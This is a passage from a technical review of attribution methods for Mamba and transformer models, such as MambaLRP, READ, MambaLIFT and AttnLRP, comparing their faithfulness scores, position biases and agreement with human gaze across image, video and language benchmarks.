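| Basic LRP | 0.820 | 5.305 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. Basic LRP uses the ordinary rule for linear layers and corrects relevance propagation only through the normalisation.

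MambaLRP also came first on every dataset for the two smaller text models, but its lead varied a lot. On Vim-Small, its score was 76% higher than Mamba-Attribution's. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model on Emotion, it scored 5.397, compared with 5.199 for basic LRP.

Some of SmoothGrad's scores are far below zero, which is stranger than being near zero. Reversing a ranking swaps its MoRF and LeRF curves, so ΔA_F changes sign but not size. SmoothGrad scored −4.228 on Emotion, so its maps would score +4.228 if their rankings were reversed, more than Mamba-Attribution. The maps evidently contain information about which tokens matter, but rank them in the wrong order. SmoothGrad scored +1.808 on the same dataset with the 130-million-parameter model, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't discuss the change of sign.

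On Vim-Small, MambaLRP scored 0.144 when only its scan rule was removed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.548 scored by basic LRP, which has none of the three Mamba-specific rules. The paper doesn't specify how basic LRP passes relevance through the scan. If it lets gradients flow through the selection parameters, as the ablated version does, then omitting one rule was much worse than omitting all three. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 97% fall in the ablation reflects the value of the scan rule.

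The comparison with the attention-based methods also has weaknesses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Ali and colleagues' released code for Vim-Small, but no such code existed for language models, so they wrote their own and took the scores from the last token's row. A mistake or poor choice in their implementation would make rollout and Mamba-Attribution look worse than they are. More importantly, both methods used scan-only matrices.

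### Scan-only against full-block matrices

Wolf and colleagues tested how much the rest of the block adds. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded how often a Vim model still classified them correctly. The table gives the area under each accuracy curve, in per cent:

| Procedure | MoRF, scan only | MoRF, full block | LeRF, scan only | LeRF, full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
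| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The full-block matrix did better than the scan-only matrix throughout, lowering every MoRF area and raising every LeRF area. For Mamba-Attribution, the gap between the two areas grew from 23.0 to 40.0 points. The choice between rollout and Mamba-Attribution, which adds the gradient, mattered less. Mamba-Attribution's gap was no larger than rollout's with scan-only matrices and 2.8 points larger with full-block matrices.

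The language results need some care because the table's caption contradicts the rest of the paper. Wolf and colleagues used Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Their activation test starts from an empty text, adds the most relevant words first, and measures the area under the resulting curve. Their pruning test removes the least relevant words first and measures the squared change in the output.

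| Test | Model | Scan only | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.3B | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| Activation | 2.8B | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| Pruning | 1.3B | 1.765 | 1.588 |
| Pruning | 2.8B | 1.239 | 1.082 |

The full-block matrix did better in all four comparisons, by about 2% on activation and 10–13% on pruning. The table's caption implies the opposite because it wrongly describes lower activation scores and higher pruning scores as better. Adding the right words first should restore the output quickly and give a large area, while removing irrelevant words should barely change the output and give a small error. An arrow in the same table also marks higher activation scores as better, and the text presents all four results as improvements. The full-block matrix also did better in tests on film-review classifiers.

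### The missing comparison

MambaLRP and the full-block matrix have each outperformed scan-only Mamba-Attribution, but in separate experiments. On ImageNet, MambaLRP's ΔA_F was 76% higher than the scan-only version's, and the full-block version's gap between LeRF and MoRF was 74% higher. These similar percentages don't show that the two methods are equally faithful, because one experiment tracked logits and the other tracked accuracy. But given the full-block version's improvement, we can't assume that MambaLRP would have as large a lead over it as over the scan-only version.

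The later studies didn't fill the gap. Kakati and Puhan included no attention-based method in their tests on VMamba. Trędowicz and colleagues left out Mamba-Attribution because of its memory requirements. They added that the only row a program would have enough memory to keep is the class token's, which READ already computes, so a comparison would not be independent. Their argument holds for the scan's row within a single block, but not for full-block matrices multiplied across layers, which follow information as it moves between positions.

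Another gap in the evidence concerns methods that only query the model. *Less is More* (2025) tests one that searches for a small set of decisive image regions, and compares it with RISE, which estimates importance from the model's outputs on randomly masked images. The comparison uses the area under the insertion curve, which tracks the model's output as the most relevant regions are restored. This area was 30.0% larger than RISE's on the base version of Vim and 25.3% larger on a large MambaVision model. These results don't show how the method compares with MambaLRP.

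None of these studies tested faithfulness on a Mamba language model with more than 2.8 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, but that model's recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNet, and the researchers didn't include MambaLRP.

### Video

Trędowicz and colleagues compared READ with MambaLRP on VideoMamba. Their third dataset, COIN, contains instructional videos of multi-step tasks. They used the same test as in READ's ablations, where the score is the restoration area minus the removal area. Besides frames and the patches within each frame, they also ranked all patches of all frames in one list. These are the results for VideoMamba-S:

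| Ranked parts | Dataset | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | Something-Something | 0.095 | 0.081 | 0.184 | 0.154 |
| Frames | Kinetics | 0.049 | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Frames | COIN | 0.063 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 0.298 |
| Patches | Something-Something | 0.281 | 0.205 | 0.451 | 0.364 |
| Patches | Kinetics | 0.241 | 0.236 | 0.536 | 0.433 |
| Patches | COIN | 0.209 | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.467 |
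| All together | Something-Something | 0.302 | 0.217 | 0.474 | 0.390 |
| All together | Kinetics | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.547 | 0.452 |
| All together | COIN | 0.243 | 0.265 | 0.610 | 0.547 |

A random ranking scores about −0.03 rather than zero, probably because the steps run from 1/16 to 14/16 of the clip. With these steps, slightly more of the clip is visible on average during removal than during restoration.

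MambaLRP is clearly better at finding the important patches. When Trędowicz and colleagues ranked all patches together, it scored best on every dataset with all three model sizes. READ's advantage is limited to ranking frames, and on Kinetics that advantage is only 0.005. With the smallest VideoMamba, MambaLRP ranked frames better on all three datasets.

Trędowicz and colleagues also averaged the methods' ranks over 54 combinations of dataset, model size, ranked parts and way of removing them. READ and MambaLRP did not differ statistically significantly. This is weak evidence of a tie, because ranks ignore how far apart the methods' scores are and many of the combinations use the same clips. They did find differences when they compared scores clip by clip for VideoMamba-S.

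READ was the most accurate at localisation in time. COIN's annotations give the start and end of each step in a task, so one can check whether a method's highest-scoring frame falls within the step. For the three model sizes, READ's top frame did in 59%, 53% and 58% of clips. MambaLRP's did in 50%, 47% and 47%, about the same as random scores (50%, 44% and 52%). MambaLRP did better than chance on a less demanding measure, the share of positive relevance that falls within the step. This was 55–57% for MambaLRP, 60–61% for READ and 50% for random scores.

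Agreement with annotations measures plausibility, though, and a fixed map can score well. On Something-Something, a fixed blob in the centre of the frame peaks inside the boxes around hands and objects 70% of the time, compared with 90% for MambaLRP and 81% for READ.

Another check is whether a method's map changes with the class being explained. For VideoMamba-S on Something-Something, MambaLRP's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.45 for READ and 0.32 for Integrated Gradients. By this measure Integrated Gradients was the most class-specific, but its rankings were far less faithful than MambaLRP's. Some overlap is reasonable, since two similar actions can depend on the same hand and object.

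### VMamba

Kakati and Puhan ran the most careful of these comparisons. They chose the settings for MambaLIFT and MambaLRP on 1,000 ImageNet images and then tested all methods on another 1,000. Replacing pixels with the mean colour gave these values of ΔA_F:

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.117 | −0.060 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.359 | 1.068 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean-colour reference | 0.420 | 0.488 |
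| Integrated Gradients, noise references | 2.539 | 2.684 |
| Basic LRP | 0.944 | 0.878 |
| MambaLRP | 3.876 | 3.716 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.160 | 3.810 |

MambaLIFT led MambaLRP by 0.284 on VMamba-T (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35) and by 0.095 on VMamba-B (0.03 to 0.16). With blurred replacement, MambaLIFT still scored higher, but its lead was much smaller (95% intervals 0.003 to 0.118 on VMamba-T and −0.029 to 0.087 on VMamba-B) and did not meet the paper's standard for superiority on either model. Kakati and Puhan had decided in advance to call two methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay within 0.10 of zero. With blurred replacement, the VMamba-B result met this standard, but the VMamba-T result narrowly missed it (0.012 to 0.109), so they conclude only that MambaLIFT is no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T.

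How the methods handle convolutions, which is unrelated to state-space models, affected the scores on VMamba-T more than the choice between MambaLRP and MambaLIFT. Both methods give extra weight to some contributions in the convolutions. On the tuning images, this rule raised MambaLRP's score from 1.891 to 3.848, a gain about seven times as large as MambaLIFT's lead in the final test. On Vim-Small, it added only 0.03. VMamba may benefit more because it also uses convolutions to divide the image into patches and to reduce resolution between stages.

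Basic LRP's deficit of 2.9 on VMamba-T isn't all due to the missing Mamba rules, because basic LRP also didn't use the extra weighting. Without the weighting, MambaLRP would probably have led it by about 1.

### How the test affects the result

The shrinking lead on VMamba shows that the choice of replacement can decide a close comparison. Replacing a pixel with the mean colour removes its own colour and may create an artificial edge with its neighbours. Blurring removes fine detail but keeps the broad layout of colours, from which a classifier may still recognise a beach or a forest. One method could therefore be better than another at finding pixels whose colour matters, but no better at finding those whose detail matters. MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients with the same noise references was above 0.9 with both replacements, so large differences appear less likely to depend on this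 choice.

Removing parts of the input can improve a model's accuracy. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked frames of COIN clips and filled the rest with the clip's mean colour. With both READ's and MambaLRP's rankings, accuracy was sometimes higher than on the complete clips, perhaps because the other frames contained distracting content. In such cases, the test can detect that a frame matters, but the usual assumption that removal destroys evidence for the class is wrong.

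The quantity that researchers track also matters. Suppose a model gives the correct class a logit of 10 on one image and 3 on another, while the runner-up gets 2 and 2.5. Removing a region lowers the correct class's logits to 5 and 2 and leaves the runner-up's unchanged. Accuracy falls only on the second image, where the prediction changes, but the first image accounts for five sixths of the total drop in the correct class's logit. A logit curve can also mislead when removal lowers both classes' logits by 5, because it falls steeply even though the model is as sure of its choice as before.

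So Wolf and colleagues' accuracy results mostly reflect images near the decision boundary, while logit results mostly reflect images whose logit changes a lot. The video tests track a probability, which depends on the competing classes but hardly changes while the model is very confident.

For methods with a reference input, the choice of reference can matter more than the choice of method. On VMamba-T, Integrated Gradients scored far above SmoothGrad when it used noise references but below it when it used a mean-colour reference, even though the test replaces pixels with the mean colour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the number of steps they used for Integrated Gradients but not the reference, so its score of 1.217 on Vim-Small may be a poor measure of what the method can do.

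Finally, Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute value of their relevance, so a pixel with a score of −5 is removed before one with a score of 3, even though removing the −5 pixel should raise the logit. This suits finding pixels with a large effect in either direction, but it penalises a method for correctly identifying strong evidence against the class, because removing that evidence early pushes the MoRF curve up.

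### The preference for the first frame

VideoMamba's first frame often gets the highest score. Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often this happened in 300 clips per dataset. With 16 frames, chance would give 6.2%, and with COIN's 32 frames 3.1%. For VideoMamba-S, the percentages were:

| Dataset | Chance | Layer-CAM | Integrated Gradients | MambaLRP | READ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something | 6.2 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 35.7 | 6.7 |
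| Kinetics | 6.2 | 86.7 | 14.7 | 67.0 | 28.0 |
| COIN | 3.1 | 71.7 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 3.7 |

READ has the weakest preference on two datasets, but on Kinetics Integrated Gradients has a weaker one.

The first frame might stand out because of the scan order. In the backward scan, its patches come just before the class token, so their contribution to the state has decayed little by then. Suppose every token multiplies the state by 0.999. A patch 100 tokens before the class token then keeps 90% of its contribution, and one 3,000 tokens before it keeps 5%. The selection parameters can offset this decay by reducing step sizes or writing some patches to the state more strongly, but without such adjustments the decay favours the first frame.

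Trędowicz and colleagues computed maps for 40 clips of pure noise to separate the effect of position from that of content. On the Something-Something model, the correlation between a frame's score and its place in the clip was −0.72 for MambaLRP, so earlier frames tended to score higher. For READ it was 0.07, about the same as for random scores. On the Kinetics model, the correlation was −0.51 for MambaLRP and −0.29 for READ.

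They interpret this preference as a bias of the attribution methods, but it could also come from the model. The model still produces a logit for a noise clip, and if it gives more weight to whatever appears in the first frame, a faithful method should show that on noise too.

The perturbation tests give some support to both views. On Something-Something, MambaLRP had a much stronger preference than READ on noise, yet it ranked the frames of real clips more faithfully (0.184 against 0.154). READ's score for frames there was higher without its later adjustments, one of which divides by how much could have reached the class token from each frame, so at least part of what the adjustments removed was probably real. On Kinetics, where MambaLRP's preference for the first frame was strongest, the adjustments improved READ's score and READ came out slightly ahead, so some of the preference there may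 well be an error. This evidence is indirect because READ makes several adjustments at once.

Changing only the class direction in READ gives a cleaner comparison. On the Something-Something model, replacing the path-averaged gradient with the gradient at the final vector moved the correlation on noise from 0.07 to −0.30, but the faithfulness score for frames only from 0.154 to 0.151. A method's behaviour on noise is therefore a poor predictor of how well it ranks frames in real clips.

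A more direct test would be to replace each frame of many clips in turn and average the change in the logit by position. The method's preference for the first frame would be an error if replacing that frame had no larger effect than replacing the others, and correct if the effect were larger by about as much as the scores indicate.

The preference also affects the temporal localisation results. With VideoMamba-S, Layer-CAM's peak fell on the first frame in 72% of COIN clips and within the annotated step in only 18%. The first frame therefore seldom belongs to the step, and a method usually loses points when its peak falls there. MambaLRP's peak fell on the first frame in 13% of clips and READ's in 4%, which could account for part of READ's six-point lead at this model size.

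These measurements are for VideoMamba. Vim also predicts from a class token, so patches close to that token in the scan could have a similar advantage, but none of these studies measured it.

### First-token attraction

Stacking many layers could produce a different position effect. In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) treat a deep Mamba model as a process in which token vectors move gradually from layer to layer. Normalisation keeps every vector at the same length, so only its direction changes. They prove that, under certain assumptions, almost all later tokens converge to the first token's direction or its exact opposite.

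Two tokens are enough to see why. The first token receives nothing from later ones, and under the assumptions its direction stays fixed. The scan adds a multiple of the first token's vector to the second, and the sign of that multiple depends on how well the later token's readout weight matches the earlier token's input weight. In the simplest case, it has the sign of the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. The angle then changes with depth t as

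dθ/dt = −c cos θ sin θ,

where c is positive. At 60° the cosine is positive, so the angle shrinks towards 0°. At 120° the cosine is negative, so the second token moves away until it points in the opposite direction. Only a token at exactly 90° stays where it is.

The model makes the strong assumptions that all channels share one decay rate and one rule for the step size, and that the weights are the same in every layer or settle quickly with depth. It also omits the convolution and the gate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a trained language model. They computed implicit attention matrices for the scan in a sample of 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The weights were spread fairly evenly in early layers but became more concentrated on the first token with depth, and in the last layers that token dominated nearly all the others. In transformers,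 researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

This theory doesn't explain the preference for the first frame in VideoMamba. The first token in the forward scan is the class token, and the first in the backward scan is the last patch of the last frame. The patches of the first frame are at the end of the backward scan, so their advantage comes from being close to the class token.

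For language models, the two effects conflict because the first token is furthest from the output. MambaLRP's maps mostly show the effect of closeness. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues asked a 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve a passkey from a long text, the token just before the generated one was the most relevant in most examples. This doesn't contradict the matrices from Falcon-Mamba, because the models differ and a weight in the scan's matrix leaves out the token's value, the gate and the effect on the logit, all of which MambaLRP includes.

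If the concentration is typical of large Mamba models, raw attention and rollout will tend to give the first token high scores whatever the text is about. Those scores would be misleading if the token had little effect on the output, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure that effect. Measuring it would require replacing the first token rather than deleting it, since deletion would make the second token first. If the replacement changed the output a lot, a faithful method should give the original token a high score, even if it is only a marker for the start of the text.

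## Are the attributions as faithful as those for transformers?

They may well be, but the comparisons made so far can't settle it. The main evidence comes from two small image classifiers, Vim-Small and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-Small. Ali and colleagues applied raw attention, rollout and a class-specific method to both, using scan-only matrices for Mamba. Wolf and colleagues then repeated the Mamba half of the experiment with full-block matrices. The table gives the areas under the accuracy curves as pixels of ImageNet photographs disappear, and the overlap with human outlines of the main object (mIoU), all in per cent:

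| Procedure | Model and matrices | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) | mIoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 36.9 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, scan only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 45.1 |
| Raw attention | Mamba, full block | 13.3 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Rollout | Mamba, scan only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
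| Rollout | Mamba, full block | 12.8 | 50.0 | 58.5 |
| Class-specific | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 60.6 |
| Class-specific | Mamba, scan only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 54.2 |
| Class-specific | Mamba, full block | 11.4 | 51.3 | 62.5 |

The transformer led on class-specific attribution by all three measures when Mamba's matrices covered only the scan, but Mamba led throughout when they covered the full block. Wolf and colleagues conclude that their maps outperform the transformer's, though some of the leads are small. In the class-specific maps, 79.6% of pixels were labelled correctly for Mamba and 79.3% for the transformer.

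### Why a better score doesn't mean a more explainable model

Ali and colleagues warn against using these results to rank architectures. The tests are meant to compare explanation methods on one model. The researchers ran them on two models mainly to show that Mamba's attention maps are about as useful as a transformer's. Mamba often had lower areas under both curves, and they suggest that it may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.

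An invented example shows how this can happen. Three models each classify 80% of images correctly, and every image has four regions. Blacking out the regions costs the "robust" model 40, 20, 15 and 5 points of accuracy. The "sensitive" model relies on the same regions to the same degree, but black areas also confuse it. After one, two and three blacked-out regions, it keeps only 80%, 60% and 40% of the accuracy that the robust model would have. The "concentrated" model relies mostly on one region, so its losses are 70, 5, 3 and 2 points. For all three models, the attribution method ranks the regions perfectly:

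| Regions blacked out | Robust, MoRF | Robust, LeRF | Sensitive, MoRF | Sensitive, LeRF | Concentrated, MoRF | Concentrated, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 40 | 75 | 32 | 60 | 10 | 78 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 12 | 36 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 26.3 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 14.3 | 65.8 |

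The gap between the two areas is 27.5 for the robust model, 16.5 for the sensitive one and 51.5 for the concentrated one, even though the ranking is the best possible in each case.

Scan-only Mamba looks like the sensitive model for raw attention and rollout, where both of its areas are below the transformer's. Sensitivity can't explain its class-specific result, because its MoRF area there is higher than the transformer's, or why the full-block maps have higher LeRF areas than the transformer's. But those higher LeRF areas would also appear if Vim-Small relied on fewer patches than DeiT-Small does. This objection doesn't apply to the improvement from scan-only to full-block matrices, because both are computed for the same model.

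One remedy is to divide each gap by the largest gap that any ranking achieves on the same model. All three invented models would then score 100%. For real images the best ranking is unknown, but a program can approximate it by removing, at every step, whichever patch lowers the output most. This takes about 19,000 runs of the model for an image with 196 patches.

The comparison with human outlines has another weakness. When Ali and colleagues averaged Vim's attention maps over the whole test set, patches near the class token had the largest weights. One version of Vim places that token in the middle of the sequence, between the patches of the image's middle rows, where photographers tend to put the main object. A map can therefore overlap with the outline because both are near the middle, regardless of what the particular image shows. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026)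 found that on datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed blur in the middle of the picture had a higher average precision than most real attribution methods.

### AttnLRP, a stronger method for transformers

The class-specific rows compare Mamba-Attribution with the original method by Chefer and colleagues, which combines gradients with relevance scores in each attention table. That was a reasonable baseline in early 2024, but transformer attribution has improved since. The most widely used successor is *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024).

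Earlier relevance propagation for transformers held the attention weights constant, so all the relevance went to the value vectors. AttnLRP treats each product of a weight and a value as MambaLRP treats the gate, and gives half of the relevance to each factor. The weights' half then has to pass back through the softmax. If x_i is the score that enters the softmax for token i, s_i the weight that comes out and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives

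x_i (R_i − s_i Σ_k R_k).

If the scores for two tokens are 1 and −1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. When the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives a relevance of 1 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.12. The second score receives −1 × (0 − 0.12) = 0.12, because its low value left more weight for the first token.

The remaining 0.76 isn't assigned to any token. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that softmax gives equal weights even when every score is zero. They treat the part of its output that doesn't come from the scores as a bias. AttnLRP therefore doesn't strictly conserve relevance at this step, and they report that most variants that do can become numerically unstable.

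Each attention score is the product of a query and a key, so its relevance again splits equally between them. Tokens therefore receive relevance for determining where the model attends. The equivalent for Mamba would be to assign tokens relevance for setting Δ, B and C, which MambaLRP does not do.

Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, which is the same idea as ΔA_F. They used a base-size vision transformer (ViT-B-16) on ImageNet and Llama-2-7B on two text tasks, classifying film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles:

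| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama-2, film reviews | Llama-2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same, with extra weight on positive contributions | 6.06 | – | – |
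| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient-weighted rollout is Chefer and colleagues' later, simplified method. Their original method was the baseline in the Mamba comparison, but Achtibat and colleagues left it out because it was numerically unstable in their preliminary experiments. If the two methods perform similarly, the transformer explanation in the Mamba comparison was less than half as faithful, by this measure, as the best one available.

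### What the softmax rule adds

The improvement on images comes mostly from giving extra weight to positive contributions in the linear layers, which suppresses noise, rather than from crediting the attention weights. This weighting raised the older method's score from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP uses the same weighting, so its other changes account for only the last 0.13. Two other results are consistent with this. Lee and Millan Arias matched AttnLRP's score on ViT-B-16 with their software set to skip the softmax. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), replacing the AttnLRP rule with the constant-weight rule in a model of gene activity left the ranking of genes nearly the same, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two comparisons.

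On Llama-2, AttnLRP scored 39–45% higher than the older method. Its handling of the feedforward layers is at least as likely to explain the gap as its crediting of queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for transformers had no proper rule for the activations in those layers. Achtibat and colleagues also compared how often the highest-scored token lay inside the correct answer to a question. AttnLRP led by only 3 percentage points (94% against 91%) on Flan-T5-XL, whose attention layers are standard, but by 46 points (96% against 50%) on Mixtral 8x7B, which adds a routing network and feedforward layers that multiply two computed quantities.

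So the results for image transformers resemble those for VMamba, where crediting selection changed the ranking only modestly and suppressing noise in the convolutions mattered more than the choice of method. In Vim-Small, however, a similar weighting to suppress noise in the linear layers made MambaLRP's ranking worse.

### Methods after AttnLRP

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) extends relevance propagation to the positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer's input. Earlier methods left it out, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance due to a token's position rather than its content. The new version reportedly outperforms AttnLRP on vision transformers of three sizes. The correction has no direct counterpart in Mamba language models, which have no separate positional encoding because the recurrence supplies the order.

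HiLRP deals with image transformers that use local windows, merge patches between stages or replace softmax attention with a linear form. AttnLRP has no rules for some of these operations. When Nishankar and colleagues used ordinary gradients for those, the relevance in five such models either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still located the object well, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault.

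Nishankar and colleagues sort every operation into four types: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance. On EfficientViT, a model with linear attention, the highest-scored point fell inside the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. The selective scan doesn't fit any of the four types, and they say it would need a fifth rule. MambaLRP's rule for the scan is an obvious candidate, since it turns the recurrence into a linear map.

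They also argue that modern vision transformers are so robust to masking that perturbation scores become uninformative. In their benchmark of 14 methods and 10 architectures, the Faithfulness Correlation score was indistinguishable from noise wherever they could compute it. But the objection doesn't apply to every perturbation test. On ViT-B-16, the area between the curves was 6.19 for AttnLRP and 0.01 for a random ranking, so that test clearly separates good rankings from bad ones. The objection is still serious for comparisons between architectures, because a good map can get a mediocre score when the model tolerates masking.

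### What a fair comparison would involve

The closest available figures are ΔA_F scores of 4.715 for MambaLRP on Vim-Small and 6.19 for AttnLRP on ViT-B-16. Both experiments used ImageNet and tracked a logit, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say they followed Achtibat and colleagues' evaluation strategy. But the transformer's 31% higher score doesn't mean its explanations are 31% more faithful, because ΔA_F depends on the scale of a model's logits. Doubling all the weights in a model's final layer would double its logits and its ΔA_F without changing its predicted classes.

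AttnLRP's scores vary widely with the experimental setup. On ViT-B-16, Achtibat and colleagues measured 6.19, while Lee and Millan Arias, who used different images, replaced patches with a blurred copy and removed four patches per step, measured 1.46. Since one method's score on one architecture can differ by a factor of four between papers, a 31% difference between two methods on two architectures can't be interpreted.

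A fair test would use two models of similar size and accuracy, trained on the same data, and apply the best attribution method to each. For images, it could compare Vim-Small, using MambaLRP and the full-block matrix, with DeiT-Small, using AttnLRP. For text, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M are a natural pair because both were trained on the same text collection. The experimenters would have to tune each method on examples kept out of the test, because AttnLRP's accuracy on vision transformers depends heavily on how strongly it favours positive contributions. They would then remove the same amount of input in the same way for both models and report each score relative to the best achievable on that model.

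Nishankar and colleagues instead remove many combinations of image segments, estimate each segment's Shapley value from the changes in the output, and check how well a heatmap agrees with these values. Measuring the agreement as a correlation gives no advantage to a model with larger logits. The result would still depend on what replaces the removed segments.

### Long contexts: Mamba against Llama

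Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared how far back in the input Mamba-130M, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B use information. They took 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, prompted each model to summarize them, and generated ten tokens per summary. For every generated token, they recorded how far away the ten most relevant input tokens were.

Mamba and Llama-3 mostly drew on tokens near the end of the input, but Llama-3 made more use of tokens at intermediate distances. Llama-2 spread its relevance most evenly over the whole text, but this is weak evidence that it used distant information well, because the relevant tokens were mostly line breaks and markers for the start of a text. Llama-2 had been trained on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, and its output became worse as the texts grew longer. It repeated the word "Ohio" in one example with 4,000 tokens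 and a single Cyrillic letter in another with 8,000. Llama-3 and Mamba still wrote sensible phrases at 8,000 tokens, and many of their relevant tokens were meaningful.

The experiment shows that both a small Mamba model and transformers can draw on distant tokens, which is roughly what Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude. It doesn't show which architecture is better at this, because Llama-3 has about 60 times as many parameters as the Mamba model and was trained differently.

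The attribution methods differed as well. For the Llama models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the older rules that treat attention weights as constant, which scored 7.85 on Llama-2 in the Wikipedia test, compared with 10.93 for AttnLRP. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore come from the method. Counting the top ten tokens also ignores how much relevance each one has, so a token 6,000 positions back counts the same whether it contributed 20% of the logit or 0.2%.

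### Comparing the maps with human gaze

In an October 2026 study, Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps from three architectures with recordings of where people looked. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet50), a base-size vision transformer and a base-size Vim to recognise bird species, facial expressions and findings on chest X-rays. None of the models saw the gaze data during training. The comparison tests plausibility, and Stefani and colleagues say that resembling people doesn't make a model better.

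Below, "overlap" means the Jensen–Shannon similarity between two maps, each scaled to sum to 1. It is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no area in common. "Correlation" means the ordinary correlation between the values of corresponding pixels.

| Images | Model | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet50 | 84.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer | 87.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
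| Birds | Vim | 84.3 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 96.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Faces | Transformer | 97.9 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Vim | 97.2 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| X-rays | ResNet50 | 78.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | Transformer | 81.3 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Vim | 63.6 | 0.82 | −0.01 |

Vim's maps are the least similar to human gaze on birds and faces, though its accuracy is close to that of the other models. On X-rays, its maps overlap with gaze the most, but their correlation with gaze is zero and Vim is the least accurate model. Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result to mean that the maps cover the right region but assign the wrong intensities within it.

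A simpler explanation is that both maps are spread over most of the image. For example, in a four-pixel image, a gaze map of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) and a model map of (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.985 and a correlation of exactly 0, although neither map is concentrated in one region. If both maps highlighted the same small region and were blank elsewhere, the contrast between region and background would normally make the correlation positive, even if the intensities inside the region were unrelated. The overlap on X-rays also varied very little between images (a standard deviation of 0.017), as we would expect from diffuse maps. However, Stefani and colleagues describe Vim's example heatmaps as highly localised, so it would help to know how widely the maps spread on average.

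The study used a different explanation method for each architecture, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the method. The figures for ResNet50 come from Grad-CAM, which weights the network's last feature maps by gradients. With Score-CAM, another method for convolutional networks, the same ResNet50's overlap on X-rays rises from 0.55 to 0.74. Vim's maps came from MambaLRP with all negative scores set to zero. The study describes MambaLRP's gate rule incorrectly, so it's unclear which version the researchers ran. The low similarity on birds and faces may be due to any of these choices.

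Resemblance to people is a poor guide to quality. When Stefani and colleagues froze most of the transformer's weights during training on X-rays, its overlap with human gaze rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 73.8%.

### Models with both kinds of layer

In a hybrid model, an attribution has to pass through both attention layers and recurrent layers. Wolf and colleagues visualized implicit attention matrices for RecurrentGemma-2B, a hybrid that combines Griffin's recurrence with local attention. They found that the matrices looked similar to a transformer's, but they did not test faithfulness on that model.

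Rollout is a poor way to combine the layers because a recurrent layer's matrix, unlike a softmax attention matrix, has no fixed scale. The arbitrary magnitude of its entries would determine how much each layer type counts in the final scores.

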